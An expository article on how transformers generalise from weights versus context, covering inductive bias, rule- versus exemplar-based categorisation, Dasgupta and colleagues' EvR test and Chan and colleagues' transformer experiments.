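# How transformers generalise from their weights and from their context

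## Learning in the weights, learning in context, and inductive bias

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and makes predictions from it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, which is now the standard architecture for language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. They also depend on the context, which is the text the model has when it makes the prediction. The part of the context that a user supplies is the prompt.

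A model can get the same information from its weights or from its context. A company that wants a model to use its price list can train the model further on the list or paste the list into the prompt. The two methods often lead to different conclusions, even though the list is the same.

### Weights, gradients and attention

Training changes the weights through gradient updates. The model predicts the next token of a training text, and a loss function scores the prediction, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so the update moves the weights a small step the other way:

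θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. A single update barely changes the model, but training consists of a very large number of updates. When training ends, the weights stay fixed. Whatever a training text contributed remains only in the weights, mixed with the contributions of every other text.

Text in the prompt reaches the prediction through attention, which Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out for neuroscientists in three steps. For each token the model computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying its current representation of the token by three weight matrices. It keeps the keys and values of all the tokens so far. It then compares the query of the current token with every stored key, which gives one similarity score per token; it turns the scores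 into positive numbers α₁, …, α_t that add up to one; and it uses these as the coefficients of a weighted average of the stored values:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_t v_t

A prompt might name the capital of an invented country and ask for it a page later. Roughly speaking, the query computed at the question can match a key from the earlier sentence, and the value stored there then feeds into the answer. A transformer stacks many such attention layers, each with several heads running in parallel, and has a feedforward network between them.

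The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are weights, which stay fixed while the model reads. The store of keys and values starts empty and gains one entry per token, up to a maximum length called the context window. The model can therefore access each item of its prompt separately, which it cannot do with its training data.

### Two ways of learning, and how to force each

In-weights learning changes the model's parameters through gradient updates, so the model can use what it has learned without having it in the prompt. In-context learning is adapting to information in the prompt while the parameters stay fixed. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken the first to a closed-book exam and the second to an open-book one. Their experiments use the same strings from an artificial language for both. They either train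 a model on the strings for up to 50 passes, or join the strings with separators such as semicolons and place them before the string they want to test.

The term "in-context learning" spread with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 could take up a task from an instruction and a few dozen worked examples in its prompt, with no gradient update. It is not obvious that this should be called learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model acquires a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and they used the term for both. Either way, the ability to use examples comes from training and is stored in the weights.

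Scores on everyday tasks rarely show whether a model has drawn on its weights or its context. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in its context. The examples helped, but the facts in the answers had to come from the weights.

Researchers use small artificial tasks to test learning in the weights and learning in context separately. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses a task built from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The transformer sees eight images, each followed by a number that serves as its label, and must then predict the label of a ninth image, the query. To test what the model has stored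 in its weights, the researchers query it with a character that had the same label throughout training, say 417, after eight examples of other characters. The context does not contain the answer, so a model that outputs 417 must have stored the pairing; a blind guess would be right about once in 1,600 tries. To test whether the model can use its context, they take two characters that were absent from training, show four examples of each, and randomly assign them the labels 0 and 1 anew for each sequence. The model can then learn the labels only from the examples, and a blind guess would be right half the time.

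An experimenter can impose the same conditions during training. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) trained some transformers on sequences whose labels never changed and whose twelve context pairs were random and irrelevant to the query, so the models could lower their loss only by storing the labels in their weights. For other transformers, they drew new classes and labels for every sequence and always included the query's class among the examples, which made stored labels useless. This second kind of training also uses gradient updates, but the weights come to hold a procedure for reading labels from the context.

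Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, applied the device to rankings as well. Either seven images kept one order throughout training while the context showed unrelated pairs, or each sequence had a new order, which its context provided. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies the device to pairs of tokens, using two tests to track how well one small model answers from its weights and from its context as it trains. In the first test, every token is rare and only a demonstration in the context reveals the answer. In the second, every token is common and the context omits the pair being tested.

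### Training from scratch, pretraining and fine-tuning

"Learning in the weights" refers to three procedures that use the same kind of gradient updates but differ in their starting weights or training data. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses data that the experimenter fully controls, as in the Omniglot task. Pretraining, the long first phase of making a language model, also starts with random weights but uses an enormous body of text that no experimenter designed. It gives the model its general abilities, including in-context learning. Fine-tuning continues gradient training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples when the aim is to teach a task.

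A result about one of these need not hold for another, chiefly because a fine-tuned model already knows a great deal before the first update. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models on terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological concepts, each paired with its identifier code. They then tested 379 terms that were absent from the fine-tuning data and that the models had previously got wrong. The models now got 5.8% of them right, but these successes were concentrated among the 41 terms for which the original model occasionally produced the correct code when the researchers made it sample answers more randomly. The gain on the other 338 was negligible. Fine-tuning had mostly brought out what the models had half-learned in pretraining, rather than teaching them to generalise from the training pairs. A network that starts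 from random weights has no such knowledge to bring out. The literature surveyed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) also suggests that fine-tuning is a slow way to teach models new facts, and may mainly teach them to retrieve knowledge they already have.

The context side of a comparison has the same problem. A small transformer trained only on label-matching sequences and a language model trained on a large part of the web have learned very different things about how to use a prompt.

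### Inductive bias

No finite set of examples determines what to conclude about new cases. If a task has two labels and ten cases remain unseen, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label those ten, all consistent with the examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's argument that a learner that accepts only what the examples strictly imply can predict nothing beyond them, so any learner that does predict must have some further basis for choosing. That basis, called its inductive bias, is whatever leads it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. "Bias" here does not imply unfairness or error.

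English speakers turn "some xylophones have remembered my yak" into a question by moving "have" to the front. A learner that sees many such pairs might conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves, or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves, since the two are the same word in these sentences. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", where the main-clause rule correctly fronts "has" and the first-auxiliary rule fronts "hasn't". Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, trained models only on questions that fit both rules and then tested them on sentences that separate the two. A small transformer trained from scratch fronted the right verb in 7% of the English test sentences, and nearly all its errors followed the first-auxiliary rule. Two pretrained models, T5 and BART, fine-tuned on the same examples, scored 87%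 and 96%. Versions of the pretrained models with randomised weights also relied mainly on word order, so size does not explain the difference.

So the same examples led to opposite rules depending on whether the model was pretrained. The first-auxiliary rule may not be a bias of untrained transformers in general, though. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), much longer training from scratch raised average accuracy to 80% on datasets where earlier work had found accuracies below 20%. The training objective also matters. Of the five objectives compared in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), only language modelling consistently led to rules based on sentence structure. Inductive bias depends on the combination of architecture, objective, length of training and starting weights.

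A transformer can learn from gradient updates or from examples in its prompt, and it may have a different inductive bias in each case. When it learns from gradient updates, its bias lies in which solution those updates tend to reach. The weights are fixed when it learns from the prompt, so the bias lies in what they compute from the examples.

### Reliance and generalisation

Which source a model relies on when both are available is a separate question from how it generalises from a given source. The Omniglot tests above address the first question. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which labels were fixed and the query's class also appeared among the examples, so a model could answer from its weights or from the context. Accuracy on the context test rose early, then slowly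 declined as accuracy on the weights test improved. Models that reuse layers, either by applying the same block repeatedly or by growing deeper through copying, kept more of their ability to learn from context than a standard twelve-layer model did.

None of this shows how a model generalises. In the context test, the query always belongs to a class whose label appears in the examples, so there is only one right answer. To expose an inductive bias, the experimenter has to fix whether the model draws on its weights or its context, then ask about a case that the examples leave open, as the unicorn sentence does. Even a model that relies entirely on its context could then draw either of two conclusions.

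Experiments on open cases disagree. In small transformers trained from scratch, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues found that generalisation from weights was rule-based, following the fewest features that explain the examples, while generalisation from context was exemplar-based, following overall similarity to the examples. Geerts and colleagues found that models which had stored a ranking in their weights could order items they had never seen compared, whereas models trained to read rankings from context, with questions only about neighbouring pairs, mostly matched and copied. On this evidence, learning in the weights is what lets a model go beyond its examples. But in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave the same invented facts to a pretrained Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, once by fine-tuning and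 once in the prompt. The model generally generalised more flexibly from the prompt, for instance to questions that reverse a stated relation. A company deciding whether to fine-tune a model on its price list or put the list in the prompt would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two kinds of experiment.

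## Rules and exemplars, and a test that tells them apart

A bat looks a lot like a bird. A child who sorts animals by overall resemblance will call it a bird, while a child who has learned that birds have feathers will not. Psychologists call sorting by feathers rule-based generalisation and sorting by resemblance exemplar-based generalisation, where an exemplar is a remembered example of a category. If both children have seen the same animals, they differ in their inductive bias.

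In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) turned this distinction into a test for machine learning systems. They describe rules as using as few features as possible, citing Gregory Ashby and James Townsend (1986). Exemplar-based generalisation uses many or all features, and for this they cite Roger Shepard and Jih-Jie Chang (1963).

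### Rules and similarity in psychology

Ashby and Townsend's theory concerns how people judge objects that vary in more than one way. Ashby and Soto, in *Multidimensional Signal Detection Theory*, illustrate it with the faces of a male teenager, a female teenager, a male adult and a female adult. Perception is noisy, so each look at a face gives a slightly different impression, which is a point on a plane with age and gender as its axes. The person's decisions divide the plane into regions. If the choice between "teen" and "adult" depends on perceived age alone, the border between those regions is a straight line parallel to the gender axis, and the theory calls this decisional separability. If a male face has to look older than a female one before the person answers "adult", the border tilts or bends. A rule about a single feature is a separable decision in this sense.

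The generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed, gives the exemplar account a mathematical form. According to Robert M. Nosofsky's home page, the idea is that people store many individual examples of a category and classify a new object by its similarity to them. In the model's usual form, the similarity between a new object x and a stored example y is

similarity(x, y) = exp(−c(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

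Here d₁ is the difference between x and y on feature 1, w₁ is the share of attention that feature 1 receives, and c sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. The attention weights add up to one. The probability of answering "bird" is the total similarity of x to the stored birds divided by its total similarity to all stored animals.

Dasgupta and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that people generalise in both ways, including one by Nosofsky, Clark and Shin (1989) and one by Scott Allen and Lee Brooks (1991). Allen and Brooks's experiment is striking because the participants already had a perfect rule. *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) describes how they sorted drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots.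 The length of the neck and the tail also varied but did not affect the answer.

After practising on eight animals, the participants saw eight new ones, each identical to a practice animal except that it had gained or lost its spots. This sometimes changed the animal's category. For example, a six-legged animal with a round body is a digger without spots but a builder with them. Participants were faster, more accurate or both when the category stayed the same, although anyone who simply applied the rule should have done equally well in either case. In a thesis on how practice affects the use of such a rule, Allen called the influence of similarity strong.

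Thibaut and Gelaes suspected that the design had exaggerated the effect. Animals were easy to classify when all three relevant features pointed to one category, and these easy animals were always in the group that shared a category with the practice animals they resembled. Participants who checked the features in the rule's order also needed only two features for every animal in that group, but all three for the rest. The effect disappeared when Thibaut and Gelaes reran the experiment with 24 students, balanced the order and excluded the easy animals from the analysis. It returned in a further experiment in which the new animals looked more like their practice counterparts. It also appeared with drawings split into separate parts, which Brooks's account had not predicted. Remembered examples can therefore sway people who have the written rule in front of them, but apparently only when the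 resemblance is very close.

There is also good evidence that people use rules. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, describe an experiment by Casale and colleagues that tested whether people could extend a learned boundary to a range of stimuli they had not seen in training. They could when the task suited a rule that is easy to put into words, typically one about a single feature, but not otherwise. The review *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* finds that people use rules when the objects are easy to confuse and exemplars when the objects are distinct.

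The psychologist Emmanuel Pothos argued in 2005 that rules and overall similarity are two ends of one continuum rather than separate processes. On this view, a rule is a similarity judgement that uses only one or a few of an object's properties. The formula above shows how that could work. If w₁ is 1 and every other weight is 0, objects that agree on feature 1 count as identical however much they differ elsewhere, and the exemplar model gives the same answers as a one-feature rule.

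Two replies from the same year dispute this. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, objected that Pothos had not shown a single mechanism, such as one neural network, covering the whole range. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected more basically that Pothos had taken the number of features a decision uses, which had been evidence about the underlying process, and made it the definition. Dasgupta and colleagues adopt the continuum, so Hahn's objection applies to their test too. If a learner counts as rule-based on their measure, its answers match those a rule would produce, but it does not necessarily contain a rule.

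### Three training sets and one new object

Each object in the test has two features, a discriminant that determines its label and a distractor that does not. In Dasgupta and colleagues' example, colour is the discriminant and shape is the distractor, so green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. Learners train on one of three sets of objects, none of which includes a green circle, and must then label a green circle.

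| Condition | Training objects | Features the green circle shares with them | Rule learner | Exemplar learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | 1 with the dax, 1 with the fep | depends on the feature it uses | undecided |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | 1 with the dax, 0 with the fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | 1 with the dax, 0 with one fep, 1 with the other | dax | undecided |

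In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the labels equally well. A learner that calls the green circle a dax must favour colour, and one that calls it a fep must favour shape, but neither answer shows whether the learner uses one feature or both. In the zero-shot condition, every training object is a diamond, so circles are new. A rule learner calls the green circle a dax because only colour distinguishes the labels. An exemplar learner does the same because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and shares nothing with the fep.

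Partial exposure distinguishes rule learners from exemplar learners by adding purple circles to the zero-shot set, so that the learner has seen feps of both shapes. For a rule learner, this is direct evidence that shape does not matter, and the green circle is still a dax. An exemplar learner instead counts shared features. The green circle shares its colour with the green diamond, which is a dax, and its shape with the purple circle, which is a fep. It shares nothing with the purple diamond, so the two labels are tied.

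Counting features gives only an approximate prediction, as a worked example with the generalized context model shows. In this example, each mismatching feature cuts similarity to a tenth. Half the training objects are green diamonds, a quarter are purple diamonds and a quarter are purple circles, the proportions Dasgupta and colleagues use to keep the labels equally common. The green circle's total similarity is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the daxes and 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0275 to the feps. The model therefore answers "dax" 65% of the time, not 50%, because there are twice as many green diamonds as purple circles. In the zero-shot condition it answers "dax" 91% of the time, so seeing purple circles lowers the rate by 26 percentage points. If the model attends only to colour, it answers "dax" 99% of the time in both conditions. The gap between the conditions therefore identifies an exemplar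 learner even when it doesn't answer "dax" exactly half the time.

Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to answer "fep" under cue conflict, because people tend to extend new names to objects of the same shape, as other researchers have documented. They also write that people typically go by colour under partial exposure and answer "dax". But the paper contains no human experiment, so the second claim in particular is a prediction. It is plausible for two simple features, though the results with builders and diggers show that people can be drawn towards a lookalike even when they know the rule.

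The test uses only a learner's answers, so it is easy to apply to very different systems. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues later adapted partial exposure to transformers.

### Measuring the two biases

Dasgupta and colleagues turn the three conditions into two numbers. An answer counts as correct if it follows the discriminant, so "dax" is correct for the green circle. The measures are:

feature-level bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

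EvR = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5, for a learner that always follows the distractor, to 0.5, for one that always follows the discriminant. EvR stands for "exemplar versus rule". An EvR of 0 means that the learner answers like a rule learner, because having seen the distractor in other objects doesn't affect its answers. A larger EvR means a stronger tendency to generalise from exemplars. Subtracting from zero-shot accuracy helps separate this tendency from a failure to learn the discriminant, which would lower accuracy in both the partial-exposure and zero-shot conditions.

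They applied both measures to film reviews from the IMDb website. The discriminant was whether a review was positive or negative, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film", which appears in about half the texts and is no more common in one kind of review than in the other. The learner was a small LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. It scored 84% in the zero-shot condition, 30.1% under partial exposure and 19.7% under cue conflict. That gives

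feature-level bias = 0.197 − 0.5 = −0.303

EvR = 0.84 − 0.301 = 0.539

In the zero-shot condition, no training reviews contained the word "film", yet the network classified reviews containing it well. In the partial-exposure condition, the word appeared only in training reviews of one sentiment, and the network misclassified most reviews that combined it with the other sentiment.

An undecided learner would have scored around 50% here, well above the network's 30.1%. The negative feature-level bias suggests that this is because spotting one word is easier than judging the tone of a review, so the network usually followed the word when the two conflicted. EvR is therefore not a pure measure of exemplar-based generalisation, and some of the 0.539 probably reflects how easy "film" was to learn. The network did use sentiment somewhat, since it scored about ten points higher under partial exposure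 than under cue conflict.

### Learners with a known bias

Before we can trust EvR on a neural network, it should give the right answer for learners whose bias is known. Dasgupta and colleagues built such learners for a simple problem, sorting points on a plane. The points formed four clusters, one for each combination of two features, with centres three units to either side of zero on each axis. For example, horizontal position might determine the label while vertical position was the distractor. One cluster was always used for the test. The two features were equally easy to learn, so accuracy under cue conflict was at chance and feature-level bias could not distort the result.

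Linear logistic regression served as the rule learner. It draws one straight line between the labels, and in this problem a line that ignores the distractor separates the training points perfectly. Its EvR was zero. Dasgupta and colleagues then added the product of the two features as an input, which lets the model treat a particular combination as special, and EvR became clearly positive. L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, reduced EvR, and L1 regularisation, which tends to push unneeded coefficients to zero, brought it back to zero. EvR therefore fell as the pressure to rely on few features increased, as it should if it tracks rule-based generalisation.

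The exemplar learner was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the label of a new point from the training points around it. Its lengthscale setting determines how far each training point's influence reaches. EvR was high at the lengthscale that best fitted the data, about 5.2 units. Shortening the lengthscale, which makes the model depend more on the nearest training points, raised EvR further, and lengthening it lowered EvR.

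These checks show convincingly that EvR can move in the right direction for the right reason, but only on a problem with two clean features that the experimenters chose. Nobody can write down the features of a review or a photograph in advance and build a matching rule learner for comparison.

On the same problem, ordinary neural networks, including one with a single layer of two hidden units, were less rule-based than the linear model and more rule-based than the Gaussian process. Widening the layer raised EvR. A deeper network had about the same EvR as a wide one with the same number of units, although depth generally lets a network represent more complicated functions. Exemplar-based generalisation therefore seems to require some capacity to draw complicated boundaries, but more capacity does not always increase exemplar bias.

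### Photographs of faces

The largest experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each image, such as "male", "blond hair" or "mouth open". Dasgupta and colleagues picked six pairs of labels and used one label in each pair as the discriminant and the other as the distractor. They then trained residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, in many widths and three depths.

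Feature-level bias varied widely across the pairs. The networks learned "male" more easily than "high cheekbones", whereas "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" were about equally easy. EvR varied with it, which supports the suspicion that the IMDb figure mixes the two biases. To separate them, Dasgupta and colleagues put accuracies on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line relating EvR to feature-level bias. The line gave a positive EvR at zero feature-level bias, so the networks leaned towards exemplars even when neither feature was easier to learn. The networks' width and depth made no detectable difference.

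Blond men are rare in CelebA, which makes them a natural case of the withheld combination. In one comparison, a small residual network learned to tell men from everyone else and then had to classify blond men. It got 75.12% right when its training images included no blond people and 60.22% when they included blond people who were not men, a drop of about 15 percentage points. In the other comparison, the network had to recognise blond hair. It did so for 68.16% of blond men when its training images included no men and 49.78% when they included men who were not blond, a drop of about 18 points.

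The direction of the effect is surprising because people usually expect broader training data to help. A network could have classified the added images correctly from the discriminant alone, but the networks still used the distractor. In practice, this means that leaving out a neighbouring group can improve a classifier's performance on an under-represented group.

Whether rules or exemplars work better depends on the data. A classifier that applies one rule everywhere will make mistakes on data with many rare exceptions, where remembering individual cases is often more sensible. Rule-based generalisation is better when familiar features keep their meaning in new combinations, as colour does in the green circle.

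### Does the test only detect spurious correlation?

EvR may just be a new name for sensitivity to spurious correlation. Under partial exposure, circles occur only among the feps, so shape and label are correlated in the training data. Machine learning researchers call such a correlation spurious when the feature does not determine the label, and they have known for some time that neural networks learn such correlations. In the zero-shot condition, the training data contains no circles, so there is no such correlation to learn.

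Dasgupta and colleagues answer by calculating how strong the correlation is and then holding it fixed. Let π₀ be the share of feps that are circles and π₁ the share of daxes that are circles. When the two labels are equally common, the strength of the correlation between colour and shape is

ρ = α / √(β(1 − β)), where α = (π₀ − π₁)/2 and β = (π₀ + π₁)/2

Under partial exposure, half the feps and none of the daxes are circles, so π₀ = 0.5 and π₁ = 0. Then α and β are both 0.25, and ρ = 0.25/√(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.58.

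Other mixtures also give ρ = 0.58. One has π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25, which make α 0.2875 and β 0.5375. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained the face classifiers on this mixture instead of partial exposure, the gap to zero-shot accuracy almost disappeared. With points on a plane, too, accuracy on the test cluster was much higher than under partial exposure, although the correlation was the same. If only the correlation mattered, the mixtures should have produced equally poor results.

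This is evidence against the claim that correlation alone determines how a network generalises, but it is weaker than it looks because the control's training data includes the combination that the test is supposed to withhold. A π₁ of 0.25 means that a quarter of the daxes in training are green circles. If π₁ is 0, the formula reduces to ρ = √(π₀/(2 − π₀)), which gives 0.58 only when π₀ is 0.5, the partial exposure condition. Every other mixture with the same correlation must therefore include some green circles. The networks may have done better on the control mainly because they had already seen examples of what they were tested on.

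The linear model provides better evidence against the deflationary reading. It trained on the same partial-exposure data as the other learners, with the same correlation of 0.58, and its EvR was zero. Every learner could have used the correlation, and whether it did depended on its inductive bias. The results on model size also count against the deflationary reading. Earlier work by Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger networks are more sensitive to spurious correlation, but EvR on the face photographs did not increase with network size.

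## Category learning in transformers trained from scratch

The networks that leaned towards exemplars on film reviews and photographs learned by gradient updates, and none of them was a transformer. In a 2022 workshop paper, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues gave transformers the partial exposure test, first with the information stored in the weights and then with it supplied in the context. They trained the transformers from random weights on artificial stimuli, so they knew all the data the transformers had been trained on.

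### Stimuli and the withheld combination

Each stimulus is a list of 64 numbers, split into two halves. Each half represents one feature, like colour or shape, and belongs to one of ten classes. Each class has a central point, and its examples are random points nearby. Neither feature is easier to learn than the other, which removes the feature-level bias that complicated the film reviews.

A transformer reads twelve stimuli, each followed by its label, and then a thirteenth, the query. It is trained only to predict the query's label. The networks had 12 layers and trained for 200,000 updates, each on 32 sequences.

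A and B are two classes of the first half, and X and W are two classes of the second half. In the earlier example with coloured shapes, A is purple, B is green, X is a circle and W is a diamond. The network sees AX and AW with one label and BW with another, but BX, the green circle, appears only in the test. A rule learner therefore gives BX the label of BW, and an exemplar learner splits its answers between the labels of AX and BW.

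Guessing between two labels would also produce an even split, so Chan and colleagues added examples with a third label. A network that guesses would choose the third label a third of the time, while one that compares BX with the examples should hardly ever choose it. As in the original test, BW appeared twice as often as the other stimuli, but the pattern of results was the same without the doubling.

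### Results of three kinds of training

To test generalisation from weights, the researchers trained networks directly on the partial exposure data, with an uninformative context. In all ten training runs, the networks always gave BX the same label as BW, so their generalisation from weights was wholly rule-based.

For the context version, the researchers first trained the networks to use context by giving them few-shot sequences. Each sequence contained three classes of stimulus, four examples of each, and a query from one of the three. The classes and labels changed with every sequence. The researchers then put the partial exposure examples in the context and gave BX as the query. The networks chose the labels of AX and BW equally often, as exemplar learners would.

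This even split is an average over many queries and ten runs, so a network may still have strongly favoured one answer on any single query. The split could arise if each network copied the label of the nearest example, or if some networks relied on the first half and others on the second.

The split also differs from what the generalized context model predicts. In the earlier worked example, that model gave the rule's answer 65% of the time, and without the doubled BW it would do so 48% of the time. The transformers split evenly with or without the doubling. Unlike the generalized context model, they apparently did not add up the similarity of every copy.

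In a third experiment, Chan and colleagues used partial exposure sequences for training as well as testing. The query in training was BX, and the correct answer was always the label of BW. The classes and labels in these roles changed from sequence to sequence, so the networks could not memorise them. On new sequences, the networks gave the rule-based answer every time, again in all ten runs.

A small transformer can therefore generalise from its context as if it were applying a rule, but it is less clear how much of a rule it learned. If the predictive feature was always in the same half of the stimulus, the network only had to learn to ignore the other half. It could then ignore that half in every new sequence, without using the examples to identify which feature mattered.

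Chan and colleagues found that adding layers, attention heads or classes did not make transformers trained from scratch more rule-based, although larger pretrained language models in the same paper did become so. They suggest that their synthetic experiments may have been too small, or that size has this effect only with the right kind of training data.

### The argument for an inherent bias

Chan and colleagues conclude that transformers have an "inherent bias" towards exemplars when they generalise from context.

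1. Few-shot training teaches a transformer to use its context without favouring rules or exemplars, because either strategy solves the training sequences.
2. Both halves of the stimulus are equally easy to learn, so a preference for one half cannot explain the answers.
3. After few-shot training, transformers split their answers to BX evenly.
4. Therefore the exemplar bias comes from the way transformers learn in context, and not from the few-shot training data.
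5. The same architecture gives the rule-based answer when it has learned the combinations through its weights.
6. Therefore a transformer has different inductive biases for the two sources of information.

The rule-training experiment adds that suitable data can override the bias in context.

Most of this argument depends on premise 1. If few-shot training itself favours exemplars, the even split shows only the effect of that training. The two sets of networks would still differ, but there would be no reason to call the bias inherent.

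### Does few-shot training favour exemplars?

Chan and colleagues defend the premise by saying that either approach is "an equally valid strategy for solving the few-shot problems". Both can reach a perfect score, but training might still make one much easier to learn.

The query's class was always among the three in the context, so a network could solve every sequence by finding the examples that matched the query in both halves and copying their label. It never had to answer a query like BX, which has no full match.

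Each label in a few-shot sequence also belonged to a single class. In the partial exposure test, the evidence for the rule is that AX and AW share a label although their second halves differ. Few-shot sequences contained no such evidence, so the networks had no chance to learn to use it.

Training may even have penalised reliance on one feature. Suppose each sequence draws its three classes at random from the 100 possible combinations. The chance that at least one of the other two classes has the same first half as the query is

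1 − (90/99) × (89/98) ≈ 0.17

In about one sequence in six, a network that used only the first half of each stimulus could not distinguish the query's class from another class. A network that compared whole stimuli would never have this problem. A rule learner could avoid it by finding a feature that separates the classes in each sequence, but this takes more computation than comparing whole stimuli to reach the same score.

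Few-shot training probably favours exemplars, but this is inferred from the design. Testing it would require few-shot sequences in which one label covers several classes. Experiments on related tasks point the same way. Geerts and colleagues, including Chan, found that transformers went beyond matching and copying in context when their training included questions about unstated parts of a ranking.

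In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) produced nearly the opposite bias by changing the training tasks. Their stimuli had two features with eight values each, and a single feature determined the category in every training task. The network could then learn a new one-feature category from 32 labelled examples in its context, but it did worse when the category depended on both features.

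Lampinen and Chan, who both worked on the 2022 paper, have since taken a view that fits poorly with a neutral default. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), they and their colleagues argue that any set of training sequences in which the context helps prediction will teach some kind of in-context learning. They regard few-shot learning as a consequence of particular structures in those sequences.

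There is still a reason to expect exemplar behaviour from attention. Leaving out a scaling constant, attention gives example i the weight

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / (exp(q·k₁) + exp(q·k₂) + …)

where q is the query vector and kᵢ is the example's key. If all keys have the same length, this weight is proportional to exp(−½‖q − kᵢ‖²), so it falls as the distance between the query and the example grows. If the values contain the labels, the output is a vote in which similar examples count for more. That is very close to the generalized context model.

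Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that gradient descent can train a single attention layer to behave like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the label of the most similar example. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also proposes a similarity-based method, in which transformers may classify in context by kernel gradient descent, where a kernel is a measure of similarity. But in its task, a point belongs to the class whose vector is nearest, so similarity is the right thing to learn.

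Attention makes exemplar behaviour easy to learn but not inevitable, because training determines the matrices that produce queries and keys. If those matrices discard the second half of every stimulus, the same attention formula gives BX the label of BW.

### Why did the weights produce rules?

The result for generalisation from weights is also surprising, given how Dasgupta and colleagues' ordinary networks behaved after gradient training. The cause is uncertain because neither team ran both kinds of network on the same data.

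Architecture is one possible explanation, because the network that Dasgupta and colleagues trained on film reviews was an LSTM. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs on strings of zeros and ones whose label depended on only a few positions. The transformers generalised almost perfectly even when 10% of the training labels were wrong, while the LSTMs fitted the errors and generalised poorly. This suggests that gradient training makes transformers better than LSTMs at ignoring irrelevant inputs.

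However, this evidence does not apply directly to the synthetic stimuli, because each position in those strings was a separate token, which attention can skip, whereas both features of a synthetic stimulus are in one token. Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that transformers prefer functions with low sensitivity, meaning that changing one input rarely changes the output. That preference cannot explain the answer to BX, because whichever of the two labels BX gets, changing one randomly chosen feature of a random combination changes the label half the time.

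The simple features may matter more. Suppose a classifier gives each class of half-stimulus a score and adds the two scores of a stimulus. It must put AX and AW at −1 or below and BW at +1 or above. The solution with the smallest sum of squared scores is

A = −1, B = +1, X = 0, W = 0

BX then scores +1, the same as BW, so the classifier follows the rule exactly. Gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards solutions of this kind, and the linear model that Dasgupta and colleagues tested was fully rule-based. A transformer would give the same answer if it treated the two halves roughly additively. Clean, well-separated features make this easy, but a film review does not divide into two such halves.

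Simple features cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary networks were only partly rule-based when classifying points in a plane, which are at least as simple. The amount of training may also matter. Those networks trained on 600 points, while the transformers trained on 6.4 million queries (200,000 updates of 32 sequences), and longer training moved small transformers towards the correct rule for forming English questions. The extra class is a weaker explanation, because it would teach a network to ignore the second half only if its examples included both X and W. Otherwise, it would give no evidence about whether that half matters.

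The combination of clean features and long training seems the most likely explanation, because it doesn't assume that transformers have any special property. If this is right, transformers trained on messier features should give fewer rule-based answers.

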